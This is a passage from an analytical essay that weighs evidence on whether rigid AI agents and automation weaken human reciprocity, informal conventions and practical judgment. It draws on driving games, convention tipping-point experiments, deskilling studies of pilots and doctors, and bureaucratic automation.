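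That last result suggests a different interpretation of the zeros. Drivers with steering assistance lose something by not taking turns in the worked example, but in the experiment an automatic swerve at full speed may have taken so little time that they lost hardly anything. If so, like yielding to a robotaxi that never yields, giving up on reciprocity would be a sensible adaptation to a better machine.

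Shirado and colleagues say that manual drivers paid a 14.7 per cent "surcharge" for the chance to reciprocate. But the drivers did not choose their cars, so their earnings do not show how much they valued that chance. The survey after the game is better evidence that they valued it at all. Players were more satisfied with the other driver when that driver had given way to them, regardless of how much they had earned.

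### After the steering assistance ended

In 15 further pairs, the researchers switched steering assistance off after five rounds, told both drivers, and had them play five more rounds by hand. The drivers did not start giving way to each other significantly more often than the researchers would have expected if the assistance had continued (*p* = 0.826), and their speed, the timing of their swerves and their use of messages did not significantly change. In 15 other pairs who gained the assistance halfway through, driving changed at once.

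This is one of very few results on how people behave after the assistance is removed, and it points towards erosion, but the evidence is weak. The five unassisted rounds lasted only a few minutes. The pairs had never driven manually together before the assistance, so they failed to build a custom rather than losing one. Pairs who never had assistance also needed time to build theirs, so their first five rounds would be a fairer comparison. Finding no significant difference between 15 pairs and a projection also does not show that the two were the same. Because partners never changed, a driver who kept charging ahead may have been responding to what that opponent had done for five rounds. Pairing drivers with a new partner, without assistance, would have better tested whether the habit carried over.

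### Real cars and virtual ones

In *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) tested whether using real cars mattered. Of 120 pairs, half drove the robot cars and half drove copies in a computer-generated landscape. Every player knew which kind they were driving. The figures below are for pairs without steering assistance.

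| | Virtual, no messages | Virtual, messages | Real, no messages | Real, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in a turn-taking pattern | 15.3% | 17.3% | 4.7% | 24.7% |
| Rounds ending in a crash | 18.7% | 22.7% | 11.3% | 10.7% |

Pairs driving real cars crashed less often than pairs driving virtual ones. They also took turns more often, but only when drivers could message each other. Without messages, drivers of real cars swerved later, which left the other driver less time to notice and use the concession. With virtual cars, messages made almost no difference. These results are some reason to distrust experiments on driving courtesy conducted entirely on a screen.

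With steering assistance, turn-taking was zero in all four conditions. One driver with assistance "wasn't really concerned about the other driver", while one without it reported, "We took turns staying on the road." The follow-up comes from much the same team and uses the same game, so the finding still needs an independent check.

### Whose machine it is

All these drivers had the assistance in their own cars. The steering system ended turn-taking by swerving for them, so neither driver needed anything from the other. It did not enforce any rule of the road, and none of the drivers faced an AI agent that kept to a rule.

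A driver who meets a strict robotaxi is in a different position. If the robotaxi always takes its right of way, the driver does best to yield, since 6 is better than 0. If it always yields, the driver does best to go. In both cases the driver's own car is still manual, and two people who meet at the next junction still have the same reason to take turns. The experiment therefore shows that a machine can stop people from reciprocating with each other, as the argument requires, but strict robotaxis don't affect people in the way the machine in the experiment did.

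Offices are a more likely place for machine assistance to change how people treat each other. Two colleagues who both want the same meeting room can agree that one gets it this week and the other next week. If each has an AI agent that settles every clash automatically, they may never need to make such an agreement. That would be an effect of delegation, and a very flexible agent could cause it as easily as a rigid one.

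Delegation can also make people more considerate. Celso de Melo and colleagues asked volunteers whether a car should run its air conditioning, which keeps the occupant comfortable but wastes energy. Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* reports that people who programmed a self-driving car in advance were more likely to turn the air conditioning off than people who decided as drivers, regardless of how selfish they considered themselves.

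The Army Research Laboratory's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* (2019) reports that people made more selfless decisions when they programmed an autonomous car in advance than when they decided in the moment. The experiments involved 1,225 people, and the effect also appeared in an abstract version without cars. The researchers had expected the opposite. Their explanation is that an immediate reward tempts people less when they are planning ahead than when they are sitting in a hot car. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes a similar result in groups facing a shared danger. Groups cooperated more and succeeded more often when participants let an artificial agent play for them, though the benefit was smaller when people and agents played in the same group. Participants also wrongly believed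 that the agents would contribute less.

These findings fit the steering experiment better than they first seem to. De Melo's volunteers decided in advance what the car would do at other people's expense. The drivers of the robot cars could not set the steering to give way every other time. They could still swerve by hand, but they had to decide on the spot, with the other car approaching. A written rule is also a decision made in advance, perhaps a more generous one than its author would have made on the spot. But companies, not passengers, program robotaxis. De Melo's experiments also do not show whether people who had programmed a considerate car were any more considerate when they next drove themselves.

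### When one member of the group is an AI

An AI agent's mere presence might also weaken cooperation among the people around it. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) tested this in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* with 236 people, who played in groups of three humans and one bot. They told some groups that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI.

In each of ten rounds, every player had 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. The game multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players, so each token put in returned 0.375 tokens to every player, including the one who gave it. Someone who cared only about money would put in nothing, but if everyone put in all their tokens, each would end the round with 150. Depending on the group, the bot always gave everything, always gave nothing, or matched the group's previous average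 contribution.

The AI label made almost no difference to contributions. They started at 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40, a typical decline for this game. Groups that supposedly included an AI gave 0.4 tokens less on average, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 3.75 less to 2.95 more. Mutzner and colleagues conclude that any effect was smaller than five tokens, a threshold they had not specified in their registered plan. People's contributions depended on how much the group had given and on their own habits.

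That looks very different from the two-player games in which Americans exploited AI partners. One likely reason is that players saw only the group's total, so they could not tell what the AI had done, and anyone who gave less to exploit the AI would also have taken from two people. An agent's conduct can matter when people can see it. People usually cooperate less with machines than with other people, but according to *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, agents built on language models closed that gap when they behaved fairly, though not when they behaved selfishly or altruistically.

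To test for spillover, each participant in the public-goods study then played a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with someone presented as another member of their group. Cooperation again did not depend on whether the group had supposedly included an AI, which is mild evidence against spillover. But every group contained a bot, so the study compared only beliefs about the fourth player and cannot show what a group without a machine would have done.

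The bots' strategies are more directly relevant to strictness. Two of the three ignored what the others did, and people contributed about as much alongside them as alongside the one that adapted. But a player looking at a total had little chance of noticing that one contributor was inflexible, whereas a claimant whose form is rejected for being two days late notices immediately.

### How strict agents could tip a convention

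Rigid agents could change how people treat each other even if nobody's attitude changed. Suppose two parties who meet can each follow either an informal convention or the written rule. If both follow the convention, each gets 2. If both follow the rule, each gets 1. If they mismatch, neither gets anything. Let *r* be the share of a person's encounters that are with rigid agents, which always follow the rule, and suppose all the people still follow the convention.

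Someone who keeps to the convention then gets 2(1 − *r*) on average, and someone who switches to the rule gets *r*. The two are equal when *r* is two thirds. Above that, a person who cannot tell agents from people does better by following the rule with everyone. As others do the same, the convention disappears and every encounter yields 1.

The two-thirds figure depends on the payoffs. If the convention is worth *v* times as much as the rule, people switch when *r* passes *v*/(*v* + 1). This threshold is 75 per cent for a convention worth three times as much as the rule and 55 per cent for one worth a fifth more, so strict agents would first displace conventions that offer only a small advantage. At the Pittsburgh light the threshold was only about 13 per cent, because guessing wrong there could cause a crash.

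Agents weaken a convention well before they reach the threshold. Suppose only a share *p* of people follow it. Following the convention then yields 2(1 − *r*)*p* and following the rule yields 1 − (1 − *r*)*p*, so the convention is worth following only if *p* is above 1/[3(1 − *r*)].

| Encounters with rigid agents | Share of people who must follow the convention for it to be worth following |
|---|---|
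| None | 33% |
| 25% | 44% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 60% | 83% |
| Two thirds | 100% |

When agents take part in half of all encounters, the convention survives if nearly everyone follows it. But an influx of newcomers who don't know the convention could end it, whereas the same influx would have done no harm when agents were less common.

The top row shows how hard the loss would be to reverse. If the agents leave after everyone has switched to the rule, the convention comes back only if more than a third of people return to it at about the same time. This loss would count as erosion, even though nobody would have lost any skill or goodwill.

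Like the Pittsburgh light example, all of this assumes that people can't recognise the agents. If they can, they follow the rule with agents and the convention with each other, and the convention remains worth keeping at any share of agents below 100 per cent. Robotaxis are easy to recognise, but people often can't tell whether a letter refusing a claim came from a clerk or an AI agent, because both may sign it the same way.

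The share of encounters that are with machines also differs greatly between settings. Robotaxis presumably make up far less than two thirds of anyone's encounters on the road. An insurer that hands all its claims to one strict agent raises the share of its customers' claims handled by a machine from zero to 100 per cent in a day.

### How small a minority can be

Experiments suggest that real people may switch earlier than this arithmetic implies. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people and divided them into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs and each typed a name for a pictured face. They gained money if the two names matched and lost money otherwise. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added a committed minority of confederates who always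 used the same alternative name.

In the five groups where confederates made up 21 per cent or less, on average only 6 per cent of the other members were using the new name instead of the old one at the end. In the five groups with 25 to 31 per cent, most members switched. In one comparison, a single extra confederate was enough to make most members switch.

Both names were worth the same, so a member who knew the true proportions would have switched only when more than half the group used the new one. The threshold is lower because people rely on what they have recently seen. In the model that Centola and colleagues fitted to the data, a member remembers about 12 encounters and picks whichever name would have earned most in them. If a quarter of the group always uses the new name, at least seven of a member's last 12 partners will come from that quarter by chance about 1.4 per cent of the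 time, compared with about 0.07 per cent for a minority of 15 per cent. Each member who switches makes the new name slightly more common for everyone else, and if the minority is large enough, these switches lead to still more. In the model, that threshold is 24.3 per cent for large populations.

The same reasoning lowers the threshold for strict agents. If people remember their last 12 encounters and choose whichever would have worked better in them, the convention or the rule, a large population abandons the convention when about 43 per cent of agents are rigid, instead of 67. This figure is only a rough guide, because the memory length comes from a naming game rather than from driving or office work, but it shows that a convention can fail while it is still clearly the better choice on average.

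Rigid agents resemble the confederates in that they never adapt and all push the same alternative. But Centola and colleagues warn that the 25 per cent figure is not universal, and three differences make it hard to apply here. First, nobody in the experiment could identify the confederates. Second, the old name was no better than the new one, whereas a custom such as the Pittsburgh left has survived because many drivers find it useful. Third, the members had only recently adopted their convention and had no attachment to it. Attachment might matter less than expected, though, because giving people in the researchers' model a bias towards the established name only slightly increased the size of the minority needed.

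The outcome of an attempt to overturn a convention can depend heavily on which convention it is. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar naming game with only language models as players. Groups of 24 copies of one model had to match on a letter, and each copy remembered only its last five encounters. The groups settled on a shared letter, usually within 15 rounds, without being told to form a group standard. Some letters won much more often than others, even when a copy tested alone had no preference between them.

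When the researchers added copies that always used another letter, the share of the group these copies had to make up before the others switched ranged from 2 per cent to 67 per cent. The share depended on the model and on whether the group tended to favour the established letter. Groups of one model abandoned a disfavoured letter without any such copies. The models were Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all long since superseded, and each group contained copies of only one model, so the percentages are weak evidence about people dealing with current agents.

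The experiment is more useful as evidence that AI agents that respond to their partners can pick up an unwritten convention, so being an AI doesn't force an agent to stick to the written rule. Such an agent in Pittsburgh might learn the left turn. But thousands of copies that mostly dealt with each other might settle on their own custom, which the people around them would then have to learn.

### Bots that sometimes break the pattern

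*Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017) describes the nearest laboratory equivalent to placing a strict agent among people. The experiment arranged 4,000 people in 230 networks of 20 positions. Each player chose green, orange or purple and could see only their neighbours, the players they were linked to. Players earned more the sooner everyone in the network had a different colour from all their neighbours. In most networks, bots held three of the 20 positions.

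The strict bots always picked the colour that clashed with the fewest neighbours. Other bots followed the same rule but chose at random in 10 or 30 per cent of their moves. The usual difficulty in this game is a clash that neither player can remove without causing another. Everyone is then making the best local choice, and the network stays stuck until someone makes a move that looks like a mistake.

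Groups without bots solved 20 of 30 networks within the five minutes allowed, with a median time of 232 seconds. Groups with three bots that acted randomly 10 per cent of the time and were placed where they had the most neighbours solved 17 of 20, with a median time of 103 seconds. This was the only one of nine bot arrangements that differed significantly from human groups (*p* = 0.015), so luck may have exaggerated the benefit, although the arrangements also differed in an overall test (*p* = 0.024).

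The strict bots in the same central positions reduced the number of clashes but made the unresolvable ones last longer. The people around them also became less random and got stuck more often. Shirado and Christakis found that bots changed how people played with each other, including people who had no link to a bot. In another experiment with 340 participants, the helpful bots had a similar effect when everyone knew they were bots.

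In this experiment, machines that never departed from a simple rule made people more rigid with each other, at least while the game lasted. But groups with strict central bots were not significantly slower than groups without bots (*p* = 0.827), and nobody tested how people played after the bots had gone. The bots' rule was also a private strategy with no authority behind it. Random deviation helped the groups, but a claims agent that approved one late form in ten at random would not be exercising judgment. Players were also less satisfied with their neighbours when the bots were noisier.

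Bots can also help by changing whom people interact with. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), 1,024 people played a public-goods game in 64 networks, and in some of them bots intervened in people's choice of partners. Cooperation in such games usually declines, but with these bots it rose from 60.4 per cent to 79.4 per cent. The bots used only local information, so an agent doesn't need to understand a group's customs to strengthen cooperation within it.

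## Whether unused judgment and skill decline

The third premise covers ability as well as custom. A group can lose a custom while every member stays as capable as before, but people who deal with strict AI agents might also get worse at judging for themselves. An existing skill can fade from disuse, and newcomers may never acquire it if a machine does the work they would have learned from. People can also keep a skill but lose the authority or confidence to use it. The remedy depends on which has happened. Practice may restore a faded skill, a newcomer needs teaching, and an official who lacks only permission could use judgment again as soon as a manager allowed it.

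### Pilots who rarely navigate

Thinking skills seem to fade faster than manual ones. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment in which pilots trained to proficiency and then stopped flying for four months. Afterwards they could still scan their instruments and handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations. Airline pilots now fly regularly, but computers do much of the work. To see whether this has a similar effect, Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who had an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator.

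The pilots' hand-flying held up well. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised without both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that tells the pilot which way to steer. Even so, turning these systems off made no significant difference to how often they strayed from their assigned course, height or speed while arriving at the airport or approaching the runway. The exception was the busy climb after breaking off a landing, when they missed 12 of 32 speed targets without the flight director, compared with 2 of 32 with it.

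The 16 pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacon, without the computer that normally follows the route for them. None had practised this recently. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly, so they remembered how the equipment worked, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which they should break off the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum height. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

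The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and then made some instruments fail. The pilots mostly noticed the problem but handled it badly. All 16 said something was wrong when the altimeter lagged, but five did not check the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 flew on until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times. This part of the experiment comes closest to testing judgment, because a pilot who doubts an instrument has to decide what to trust instead, much as a clerk must when he doubts that a rule fits a case.

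Casner and colleagues did not test the same pilots earlier in their careers or compare them with pilots who navigate by hand every day. Some may never have been good at diagnosing rare faults. The results are consistent with a decline from disuse, especially because the pilots did worst at the tasks that computers had taken over most completely, but they do not show that the pilots' skills had declined.

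### Doctors before, during and after AI

Research on colonoscopy does compare the same doctors over time. During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then performed colonoscopies with or without it, depending on the date. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

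In the three months before the software arrived, these doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4 per cent among patients they examined with the software off. The fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons other than age and sex. The detection rate also fell most at the centre where it started highest, which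 could partly be because an unusually good period was followed by an ordinary one.

Another reason for caution is that doctors also found adenomas less often with the software on, in 25.3 per cent of patients, than they had before it arrived. Randomised trials have generally found that such software raises detection, so this drop suggests that the patients or the workload had changed. But a loss of skill that the software only partly made up for would produce the same result.

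In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that the doctors had redirected their skill. If software reliably detects polyps, a doctor may spend less effort on scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. The number of advanced adenomas found per patient stayed almost the same, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after, which fits their suggestion. But those rates are based on only about 50 advanced adenomas in the first period and 40 in the second, too few to settle the matter. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, which trials should now test.

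A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without the software, then with it, and then without it again. Its percentages count patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so they are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

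| | Before AI | With AI on | AI off that day but still in use | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | Not measured |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | Not measured | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | Not measured | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group performed significantly worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors were affected because they were still using the software on other days, and that the effect may disappear with time. If so, the Polish doctors had adapted to the software without losing the skill, as drivers in the enforcement studies adapted to cameras.

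The Norwegian result does not rule out a decline. Its margin of error allows a fall among the experienced doctors from 28.3 to about 23 per cent. The software had not helped those doctors while they had it, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss. Some of them also did very few examinations in the last phase.

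A larger study, described in *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), suggests the same. Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors over three years and 4,712 colonoscopies. In examinations without the software, doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving, and those who had started with low rates did not change significantly. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the study covered a single centre and that some of the researchers had helped develop the software.

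*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no direct evidence beyond the Polish study that clinicians lose skill after using AI. That study also concerned spotting polyps, which relies mainly on trained perception rather than on recognizing when a rule doesn't fit a case.

### Learning with the answer at hand

The evidence on newcomers is stronger because researchers can assign learners at random. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension, with 1,222 people in the United States. Half could ask a chatbot for the answers as they worked. After 10 to 15 minutes the researchers removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone.

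| | Solved, had AI earlier | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, had AI earlier | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The second experiment gives a better estimate for fractions because, in the first, the researchers excluded people who solved too few practice problems. This removed weak participants from the group without AI but kept weak participants in the AI group if the chatbot had given them the answers. The difference in skipping in the second experiment could be due to chance.

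Much of the gap is probably missed practice, since these adults had not forgotten fractions in 15 minutes. The people without AI had just worked through 11 or 12 problems themselves, while many of the others had copied answers. In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers scored 11 points lower on the final problems than on an easy test at the start, while the group without AI scored about the same on both. The final problems were harder, so practice may have kept that group's score from falling.

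Skipping is a different kind of loss, because someone who skips a problem may still know how to solve it. Liu and colleagues suggest that unaided work feels slower and harder after people get instant answers, and that people who never struggle with a problem do not find out what they can do. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so skipping mostly reflected unwillingness to try. But the researchers tested everyone immediately, so nobody knows whether the reluctance lasted until the next day.

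How much people learn seems to depend a good deal on how they use the AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks with an unfamiliar code library. Those with an AI assistant scored 17 per cent lower on a quiz about the library afterwards and were not significantly faster. Groups that asked the assistant for explanations, or asked only about concepts, averaged between 65 and 86 per cent on the quiz, while groups that relied on it to write or repair their code averaged between 24 and 39 per cent. However, participants chose their own approach, so the higher scorers may have asked more questions because they were more curious.

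*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People asked for help more often when it was easy to get, and those who asked did worse once it was no longer available. Outside the laboratory, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted work even if only one has learned from it. Yao's results suggest that supervised contests that ban AI admit programmers who used it alongside practice and exclude those who used it in place of practice.

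None of this establishes a general decline. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why one would be hard to detect. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but they are small. Companies' records cover millions of users but show only how people use skills they already have. A firm could therefore see its output rise for years while its new staff learned less than their predecessors. Medical educators call the extreme case "never-skilling". It can happen because learners never find out when to trust an AI's output and when to check it, according to a news article on medical training (Cottingham, 2026).

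### Using a machine and merely meeting one

All these people gave part of their own task to a machine. But a driver who meets a robotaxi still has to steer, brake and judge gaps, so those skills don't go unused. If the robotaxi stops behind a furniture van, going round it may even take more skill than following a human driver round the van.

Drivers may lose some skill when their own cars assist them. For *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026) interviewed 60 Australians whose cars had features such as parking sensors and lane-keeping assistance. Several felt that their parking had got worse. One man said his wife couldn't reverse into a space properly when the garage lent her a car without a camera. These are impressions, and some people may have lost confidence more than skill. But the paper also cites a 2019 study by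 Miller and Boyle, in which drivers who had used lane-keeping assistance continued to look away from the road for longer after they went back to steering for themselves. Neither study suggests that drivers lose skill because other people's cars have these features.

The distinction also shows that strictness is not what weakens a user's skill. The chatbot in the fraction experiments gave people whatever they asked for. A claims agent with excellent judgment would leave clerks fewer hard cases than a rigid one would, because customers would have less reason to complain to a human. If skills decline through disuse, a rigid agent that people often have to correct may do less damage than a flexible one that rarely needs correction.

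People who merely deal with a strict agent could still lose the habit of asking for exceptions. A claimant who has learned that an insurer's AI agent never accepts a late form may stop explaining why a form is late, even to a human clerk who would have accepted it. The claimant would still know how to make the case but would no longer expect it to work. The clerk would then hear fewer such requests and get less practice deciding them. Nobody appears to have tested whether this happens.

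### Officials, clients and system designers

In offices and public services, the system that takes decisions away from its users, the staff, also denies exceptions to bystanders, the public. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), by the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, described this change well before language models, mainly using the examples of student grants and traffic fines in the Netherlands. Officials had once met applicants or stopped motorists in person and had some discretion over how to apply the rules. Later, they entered details into a computer that guided them to a decision. Eventually the computer made most decisions itself, and the remaining staff designed the system, managed it or answered questions from the public.

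Bovens and Zouridis argued that discretion had moved to the people who design the systems and turn laws into software. Those designers interpret the law once for everyone, usually without meeting any of the people affected. A front-line official may realise while talking to a student that their family circumstances don't fit any box on the form, whereas a designer has to imagine that case in advance. So the judgment that remains is partly a different skill, and fewer people practise it.

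Rigid rule-following changes who has the authority to decide before it changes anyone's ability to judge. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority made many parents repay a whole year's allowance over small shortfalls or missing paperwork, and for years the courts accepted that the law required this. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the authority, advised that it had wronged one group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on the advice. In October 2019 the highest administrative court ruled that the law did allow proportionate repayment. Officials and judges had applied the rule too strictly, although software had helped select some of the parents for checks. Palmen could still recognize that the authority had treated parents wrongly, but she lacked the power to correct it.

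If a manager restores such authority soon enough, staff may be able to use it immediately, much as drivers in Drachten managed without traffic lights. After twenty years, most of the staff might never have decided an exception. An office without this authority can therefore lose the skill as people retire, even if nobody forgets it. To test this, researchers would need to give the same difficult files to staff from offices that automated at different times, with full freedom to decide them.

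### Practice in hard cases

The philosophical case for expecting a decline goes back to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle held that people become just by acting justly, as builders learn by building. Laws have to be written in general terms, so they will sometimes give the wrong result in a particular case, and a fair-minded person then corrects them as the lawmaker would have wanted. Knowing when to do this takes practical wisdom, the ability to see what to do in a particular situation. He thought young people could excel at geometry but lack practical wisdom, because it depends on experience of particular cases. If that is right, people whose work no longer includes such cases lose the means of learning to judge them.

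The psychologist Barry Schwartz and the political scientist Kenneth Sharpe apply this argument to modern professions in *Practical Wisdom* (2010), arguing that detailed rules deprive judges, teachers and doctors of the practice that judgment needs. One of their examples is Lois Forer, a Philadelphia judge who gave a man a shorter sentence than state law required for robbing a taxi driver with a toy gun. When a higher court ordered the full five years, Forer resigned. She lost the authority to use judgment she already had, so the argument about practice applies better to a judge who starts work under the mandatory sentence and never has to weigh one case against another.

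In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), the philosopher Shannon Vallor compares moral skills to the craft skills that workers lost when machines took over production. Handing morally difficult work such as caring for the sick to machines could deprive people of the experience through which they develop moral skills. Vallor argues that well-designed technology could also improve these skills, and she does not think their decline is inevitable.

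This argument assumes that people learn from practice, which requires feedback. A clerk who accepts a late form because the claimant reports having been in hospital seldom finds out whether the story was true. Twenty years of such decisions might make the clerk more confident without improving the decisions. The argument also depends on how far judgment carries over from one activity to another. A clerk could maintain a general ability by raising children or settling arguments between colleagues, but would have to keep deciding claims to maintain one specific to insurance. The pilots' results suggest that skills can be quite specific, since the same people flew well by hand but navigated badly.

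Defenders of automation reply that taking over routine work frees people to focus on hard cases, and they usually cite calculators. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) recounts that people once feared calculators would ruin pupils' arithmetic, but schools protected the basic skills and moved on to higher-order reasoning. It adds that the comparison may not hold for AI, which is increasingly taking over judgment and interpretation too.

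The pilots offer a partial test of this reply, because cockpit automation is supposed to free them to follow the progress of the flight. Casner and colleagues asked them every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. Pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time with the autopilot on, and 7 per cent of the time with neither autopilot nor flight director. So some of the freed attention left the flight, though most of their thoughts stayed on it. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (*r* = 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (*r* = 0.76). Casner and colleagues took this to suggest that pilots keep their skills by actively following what the computer does. But less attentive pilots might have made more errors even without automation.

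In an office, whether unused judgment declines depends on whether hard cases still reach a person. Suppose ten clerks at an insurer handle 10,000 claims a year, and the rule for deciding claims gives the wrong answer in 200 of them. The insurer then brings in an AI agent and keeps two clerks. A well-designed agent might pass them 500 doubtful claims, including 150 of the 200. A rigid agent might decide every claim itself, so the clerks would see one of the 200 only when the claimant appealed. If one in ten appealed, the clerks would see 20 of them.

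| | Clerks | Hard cases they see | Hard cases per clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI agent | 10 | 200 | 20 |
| Agent passes on doubtful claims | 2 | 150 | 75 |
| Agent decides everything, with appeals | 2 | 20 | 10 |

With the agent that passes on doubtful claims, the two remaining clerks get almost four times as much practice as before, while the other eight get none. With the rigid agent, even those who remain get half as much. The refusals to make exceptions that researchers found in language models therefore matter here mainly if the model also fails to refer the case to someone. Even the busy clerks in the middle row practise only part of the skill, because the agent picks out the doubtful claims and the clerks no longer have to notice an odd case among hundreds of ordinary ones.

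An employer can keep some practice in the job. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and measure how well doctors do with and without it. The cockpit results suggest that it matters which cases people practise. Pilots who had at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training handled the simulated failures no better than the others, possibly because airlines rehearse the same few familiar faults. An insurer that gave its clerks the same hospital story every year would probably teach them to recognise little beyond that story.

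## What informal conventions are worth and what strict compliance gives

An insurer whose clerks have lost the skill of deciding hard cases may still be better off overall if strict rules have prevented enough fraud, error and favouritism. The fourth premise, by contrast, is that people lose more in conventions and judgment than they gain from strict compliance. Nobody seems to have measured both the losses and the gains in the same setting, so any comparison has to combine evidence from different settings.

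### Working to rule

Workers sometimes pressure an employer without going on strike by working to rule, doing everything the rulebook requires and nothing more. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott describes Paris taxi drivers who protested by obeying the traffic code to the letter, which brought the city's traffic to a halt. During a long dispute at the heavy machinery maker Caterpillar, workers went back to the procedures engineers had written for them and stopped using the faster ones they had worked out on the job.

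Scott's explanation is that formal systems depend on practical knowledge they do not record. An engineer can write down the order in which to assemble a gearbox, but not everything an experienced assembler does when a part fits badly. Scott called this knowledge *metis*, a Greek word for practical cunning, and argued that grand plans fail when planners ignore it. Tennant, Neels and colleagues (2021), in *Code, Culture, and Concrete*, find the same gap in traffic law. A computer scientist at a self-driving car company complained to them that the law is incomplete and that people often settle who was liable only after a crash, whereas a robotic car needs that settled in advance.

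These protests are good evidence that written rules work badly when people follow only the rules. A strict AI agent would probably do less harm than the protests do, because protesters want delay and choose the slowest reading of every rule, while a company that runs an agent wants the work done and can rewrite a rule that gets in the way. But protesting workers keep their practical knowledge and can use it again when the dispute ends. An employer that replaces them with strict agents can't recover as easily, because the people who knew the shortcuts have left.

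### Who gets the courtesy

A work-to-rule protest shows what an organisation gains from its informal practices, but not whom those practices hurt. The old order of priority at De Drift and the left-turn convention in Pittsburgh both worked best for people who already knew them. Cyclists struggled with the one at De Drift, as newcomers did with the one in Pittsburgh.

People who know a convention well can still benefit less from it. Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2014), in *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, tested this at a marked crossing in downtown Portland, Oregon. Three Black men and three white men in their twenties, similar in height and build and dressed identically, took turns walking up to the kerb, facing the traffic and waiting until a driver clearly yielded. Observers recorded 88 usable crossings and 168 drivers.

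| | Black pedestrians | White pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Cars that passed before one yielded | 2.02 | 0.98 |
| Average wait | 9.79 s | 7.40 s |
| First car stopped | 48.8% | 55.6% |
| Two or more cars passed | 45.2% | 22.2% |

The difference in how often the first car stopped could easily be chance (*p* = 0.53), but the other three differences are harder to attribute to chance (*p* of about 0.02 each). Much of the gap therefore opened after one driver had gone by. Goddard and colleagues suggest that later drivers copied the first or used that driver's conduct to justify their own. With only three men in each group, some of the difference could come from other traits of those individuals. The statistical tests also treat the 88 crossings as if each had a different pedestrian.

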